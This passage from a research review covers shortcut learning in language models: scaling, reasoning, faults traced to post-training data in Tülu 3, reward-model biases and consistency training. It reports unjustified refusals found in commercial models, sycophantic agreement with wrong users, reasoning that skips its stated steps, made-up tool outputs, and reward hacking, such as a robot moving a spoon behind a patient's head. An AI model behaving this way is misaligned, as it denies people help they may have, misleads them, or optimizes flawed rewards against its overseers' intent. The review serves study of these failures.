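Larger models resist some misleading cues better. On HANS, the test of word overlap described earlier, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa outperformed the base versions after the same fine-tuning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found a stronger effect of size with a different kind of cue. They asked 13 models to finish partly completed solutions to mathematics problems, after planting errors in some of the solutions. The largest models had about a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

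A planted arithmetic error reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, but larger models were much more robust. Errors in converting units remained a problem at every size and lowered the accuracy of medium-sized models by more than 5%. Cues that tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what it is told, reduced the accuracy of small models by about 10%, and this drop shrank only slightly with size.

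These cues come from the prompt, not from a correlation in the training text, so the results aren't direct evidence that scaling removes learned shortcuts. They do suggest that size could help when the input contains better evidence than the cue. The problem contains the information needed to notice an arithmetic error, and a larger model is better at using it. When the nouns are missing or the person is unknown, the input lacks such evidence.

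### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting a model compare a cue with the rest of the input before it answers. Grok 4.7, the only model in the noun-removal study that reasoned before answering, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%). The other models retained at least about twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, except Mistral Large 3, which retained about one and a half times as much.

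This is weak evidence that reasoning reduces reliance on cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Grok on only 400 items per task and could not correct for answer bias, because the model doesn't return scores for its answers. At that sample size, a typical sampling error of 2.5 points in accuracy would change the 43% by six or seven points. Grok also showed the usual pattern on the new sentence pairs, retaining 50% without nouns in the MNLI style and 42% in the cue-free style, so it can use the same cues as the other models when they are available.

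*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found mixed results when it gave misleading captions or incorrect reasoning to models that answer questions about images. Several remained highly accurate, but models relied on the text in their prompt or reasoning, and those with similar accuracy on unaltered inputs could differ in robustness.

A model can also skip the reasoning when a shortcut is available. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems with written intermediate steps. In some problems, the value of one number correlated directly with the solution. Throughout training, the models bypassed the intermediate steps more often on these problems than on the test set as a whole. When a model does this, its written steps may not show how it reached its answer.

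## Do later training stages remove shortcuts or add them?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually *post-train* it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Developers then train it to produce answers that people prefer when comparing pairs, or answers that earn a reward from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics solution ends in the right number.

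Post-training could remove shortcuts, since any new example may be a counterexample to one, but it can also add them. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior, and the prompts in a dataset tend to share a style. If most of the prompts in formal English come from a set of programming exercises, formal English predicts code. The datasets also contain examples of when to use a behavior but few of when not to. The models in the surname study had trouble learning this boundary from refusal fine-tuning.

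### Tracing faults to the training data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in Tülu 3, a post-trained version of the language model Llama 3.1. They chose it because its developer, the research institute Ai2, released all the training data. The supervised stage has about 940,000 prompts.

| Cue in the prompt | What Tülu 3 does | Pattern in the supervised data |
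|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary | Writes code that nobody requested | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one programming dataset |
| A question about who made another company's model | Sometimes names Ai2 | 220 prompts teach the model who made it |
| "When did X invent Y?" | Denies true inventions | About 250 prompts name a false invention, and the answers reject it |
| LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas | Writes code for a mathematics tool it can't run, and makes up the output | In one dataset, 23% of prompts use LaTeX and 65% of answers use the tool |
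| A mathematics problem in two parts | Ends with "I hope it is correct" | 93% of such prompts have an answer with this phrase |

The identity prompts make up only 0.02% of the data. As with planted associations, a small share does not prevent the model from learning the shortcut, because the other prompts are hardly ever about who made a model.

Tülu 3 was trained on a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users, including 250 questions about false inventions. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer says that he didn't. When a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly says that he didn't. Two rules fit the 250 examples equally well, one that rejects false claims and one that rejects any question in this form. The training data for Llama 3.1, the model Tülu 3 was built on, probably mentioned Franklin's lightning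 rod many times, but Tülu 3 still learned the second rule.

To find the causes, Murray and colleagues had a language model describe every training prompt and every answer in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Their tool takes a faulty answer, picks out the phrases that describe the fault, and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers. It then counts the kinds of prompt that came with those answers. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 came with prompts in formal and elaborate language.

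A count like this shows only a correlation, so they also retrained models on altered data. Either removing false-invention prompts or adding prompts about true inventions with correct answers made the models deny fewer true inventions. All the retrained models still rejected over 90% of false inventions, so these changes did little harm to the intended behavior. Removing the larger push-back dataset also reduced the denials, so the fault depended partly on prompts in other forms.

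The closing phrase "I hope it is correct" instead comes from supervised fine-tuning, which rewards accurate imitation. If 93% of the training answers to two-part problems contain the phrase, an ideal imitator would use it in 93% of its answers to such problems. Models retrained on data without the phrase never used it, and when the researchers mixed answers with and without it, its frequency in the models' output changed with the mixture.

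### What reinforcement learning and model size changed

After supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning using checkable rewards. Ai2 published the model after each stage, so Murray and colleagues could add a cue to ordinary prompts and measure how strongly each version responded. The responses generally persisted through the later stages, though some grew and others shrank, with no pattern that the researchers could predict.

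Most surprisingly, Tülu 3 used the imaginary tool 50% more often when the researchers rewrote mathematics problems in LaTeX without changing their content. Its accuracy fell because the made-up outputs were often wrong. This happened even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

Another test used 1,500 logical reasoning questions. Tülu 3's data include tasks that involve extracting information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and answers such as "YES". When Murray and colleagues put the reasoning questions in this format, Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens, often giving a one-word answer instead of its usual working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The results of Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed only slightly, so the format itself had not made the questions much harder.

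Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same supervised data. All three versions learned, to a significant degree, to associate three cues with particular kinds of response. For instance, a question in Malay or Indonesian led to a short answer. The smallest model learned the associations most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Three cues are a small sample, but a fifty-fold increase in size did not remove any of the associations, as one would expect if the data contained little evidence against them.

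### Searching commercial models for faults

Murray and colleagues also searched for such faults in commercial models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer versions have since replaced. Their search program takes a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and writes prompts that each combine up to five features. Another model scores how badly each answer fails. In the next round, the program favours features from the prompts that led to the worst failures.

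In one search, researchers found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They then tried many rewordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its answer evidently depended on the wording and not the sum, although they found no clear rule for which wordings caused the error.

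The search for unjustified refusals ended with 75 prompts for each model. GPT-5.1 gave such a refusal to all 75 of its prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 to about 1% of its own. In the search for wrong contradictions, the rates were 52% for Haiku 4.5 and 23% for GPT-5.1. The program kept the prompts that scored worst, so these percentages measure how easily the search found faults, not how often the models fail in ordinary use.

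But the faults persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. Across 100 sampled answers to each version, the average failure rate was still generally in the tens of percent. Adding Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. The developers of these models don't release their training data, so only Tülu 3 provides evidence linking such faults to particular datasets.

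### Rewards learned from preferences

Optimizing a model against human preferences often requires a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from examples of people choosing between two of them. If it gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit people's recorded choices between answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If people tended to choose longer answers because these were also more complete, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself.

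Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem with simulated robots, for which the true reward is known. They trained reward models on 52,326 preferences between pairs of recorded movements, then trained robots to maximize either the learned reward or the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
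|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, instead of a small distance between them. These two measures agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face. But the difference is negative when the spoon is behind the patient's head, so a spoon there scored higher than one at the mouth. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

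A reward model can therefore predict preferences almost perfectly and still be a bad target for optimization. The test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, but the robot searched for the highest-scoring movements, even if they were unlike anything from that source. Tien and colleagues confirmed that the learned rewards gave the resulting failures higher scores than the successful behavior, so the robots failed by optimizing the rewards they were given.

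Removing input features that had no effect on the true reward, such as the angles of the robot's joints in the reaching task, greatly improved the results. Accuracy on held-out preferences poorly predicted which reward models would work, and some with over 99% accuracy failed. These reward models were not pretrained, though, so the effect may differ in size for language models.

Even slight reliance on a spurious feature can matter once another model is trained to maximize the predictor's score. In the ridge regression example, the predictor gave a weight of about 0.73 to the core feature and 0.23 to a spurious one. If these features were an answer's quality and its length, lengthening the answer by four standard deviations would raise its score by about 0.9, while improving its quality by one would raise it by about 0.7. Padding is easy, so a language model trained on this score would probably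 learn to pad. The flaw would be hard to notice on ordinary pairs of answers, because the longer answer is usually the better one.

### Length, flattery and style in language reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models for language have favoured longer answers, regardless of content, since their first applications. It also lists other biases in current models, including a preference for confident answers and for answers that agree with the user. The favoured features tend to occur together, so correcting for one can shift optimization pressure to another. For example, a developer who penalizes length may get shorter answers that agree with the user more.

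The direction of length bias can also differ between tasks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions in its mathematics experiments. This is consistent with reward models learning whatever associations their preference data contain, and it means a fixed length penalty would make some of them worse.

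Ravuru and Srivastava searched for such associations in RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals always had the same label, with an odds ratio of 161, compared with 2.86 for the association between "never" and contradiction in MNLI. Length had an odds ratio of 2.0 even in a subset designed to be neutral. In the precise instruction-following subset, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model used these cues, but one that did would score well on such a benchmark without judging the content.

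Newer tests therefore set style against quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark whose hard setting pairs a better answer in a plainer style with a worse one in a more elaborate style. Accuracy on these pairs serves the same purpose as worst-group accuracy.

Developers can reduce a bias they know about. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models that their developers had already trained to ignore length. In one, a further correction for length changed the scores of shorter answers by less than 10% and of long answers by up to 20%. The paper describes the remaining bias as an overcorrection, so the earlier training seems to have gone slightly too far.

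Replacing the learned score with a checklist doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the checklist weight went to items about what an answer should contain. Longer answers satisfied more of these items, while length made no difference to whether answers satisfied the items about what to leave out.

### Training a model to agree with itself

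Some post-training methods use the model's own answers as training data. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving similar outputs across different samples or versions of a prompt. One method generates three answers to each prompt and trains the model on the one it was most confident in. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on models they had first given specific faults.

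One fault was a spurious correlation between positive ratings and mentions of ambiance. Models were fine-tuned to rate restaurant reviews on data in which all the positive reviews mentioned the ambiance and none of the negative ones did. They were then tested on 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern. Before consistency training, the models followed the ambiance cue about 40% of the time.

The models also learned sycophancy from data without counterexamples. They trained on about 20 problems in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. The user was always right, so the data was equally consistent with checking the arithmetic and with agreeing with everyone. When users later gave wrong answers, the models agreed with them 78% of the time on average.

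The table shows how many runs ended with a weaker fault than before. If the training made no difference, about half would.

| Training | Ambiance cue weakened | Sycophancy weakened |
|---|---|---|
| All seven consistency methods | 86 of 173 runs | 43 of 174 runs |
| Only the 70-billion-parameter models among these | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| One answer per prompt, with no selection | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
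| Answers chosen by a separate reward model | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Consistency training neither strengthened nor weakened the ambiance correlation overall. This makes sense if the model labels its own examples, because those labels add no outside evidence about whether ambiance matters. Two other methods train a model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it would without the cue. One reduced reliance on the cue by an average of 13 points and the other increased it by about 10, but neither result was statistically significant. The largest models improved in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. Africa and Mani consider these results exploratory because they come from only two models, with one run per method.

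Sycophancy usually became worse, and selecting answers by score could have this effect. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with the user in 30% of its answers, and a reward model always scores agreement higher than correction. The best-scoring of three answers then agrees whenever at least one of them does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If the reward model always scored corrections higher, the best-scoring answer would agree only when all three did, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 3%. Africa and Mani prove more generally that choosing the top-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to.

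However, this relation was mostly weak in their experiments, so selection explains little of the overall pattern. It may still contribute to sycophancy, since four of the five methods that select, filter, revise or score answers raised the average rate of sycophancy by 4 to 8 points, while training on a single answer per prompt barely changed it. The researchers also note that sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, which makes them easy to reproduce consistently.

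Earlier post-training appeared to protect models from becoming more sycophantic. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, but had almost no average effect on the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the two versions also differ in their supervised training.

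### When a later stage can remove a shortcut

The Tülu 3 experiments suggest that a few hundred supervised counterexamples can repair a shortcut that a few hundred examples created. Reinforcement learning can also work against a shortcut, but only under narrower conditions. Suppose that, when a cue is present, a model follows the shortcut with probability p and otherwise responds properly. The shortcut earns an average reward of R_s and the proper response R_o. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the gradient on the log-odds of the shortcut is

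p(1 − p)(R_s − R_o).

The model moves away from the shortcut if R_s is lower than R_o. But at p = 0.99, the factor p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, because the model almost never produces the proper response and so rarely receives the higher reward for it. A supervised counterexample provides the proper response directly, and its gradient has size p, or 0.99. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the supervised gradient is at least 100 times as large as the reward-based one at p = 0.99, and at least twice as large at p = 0.5.

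The formula may also explain why reinforcement learning doesn't remove some shortcuts. Adding "I hope it is correct" doesn't change whether a solution is correct, so R_s equals R_o and a reward for correct answers doesn't discourage the phrase. The imaginary mathematics tool does lower accuracy, but reinforcement learning can discourage its use only on training problems that trigger it. If few training problems used LaTeX, the shortcut would have lowered the model's average reward only slightly. Murray and colleagues did not test this explanation.

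A correct reward does not by itself prevent shortcuts. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of going to the coin. Both habits earned the same reward, and training would have favoured going to the coin only if some levels had placed it elsewhere.
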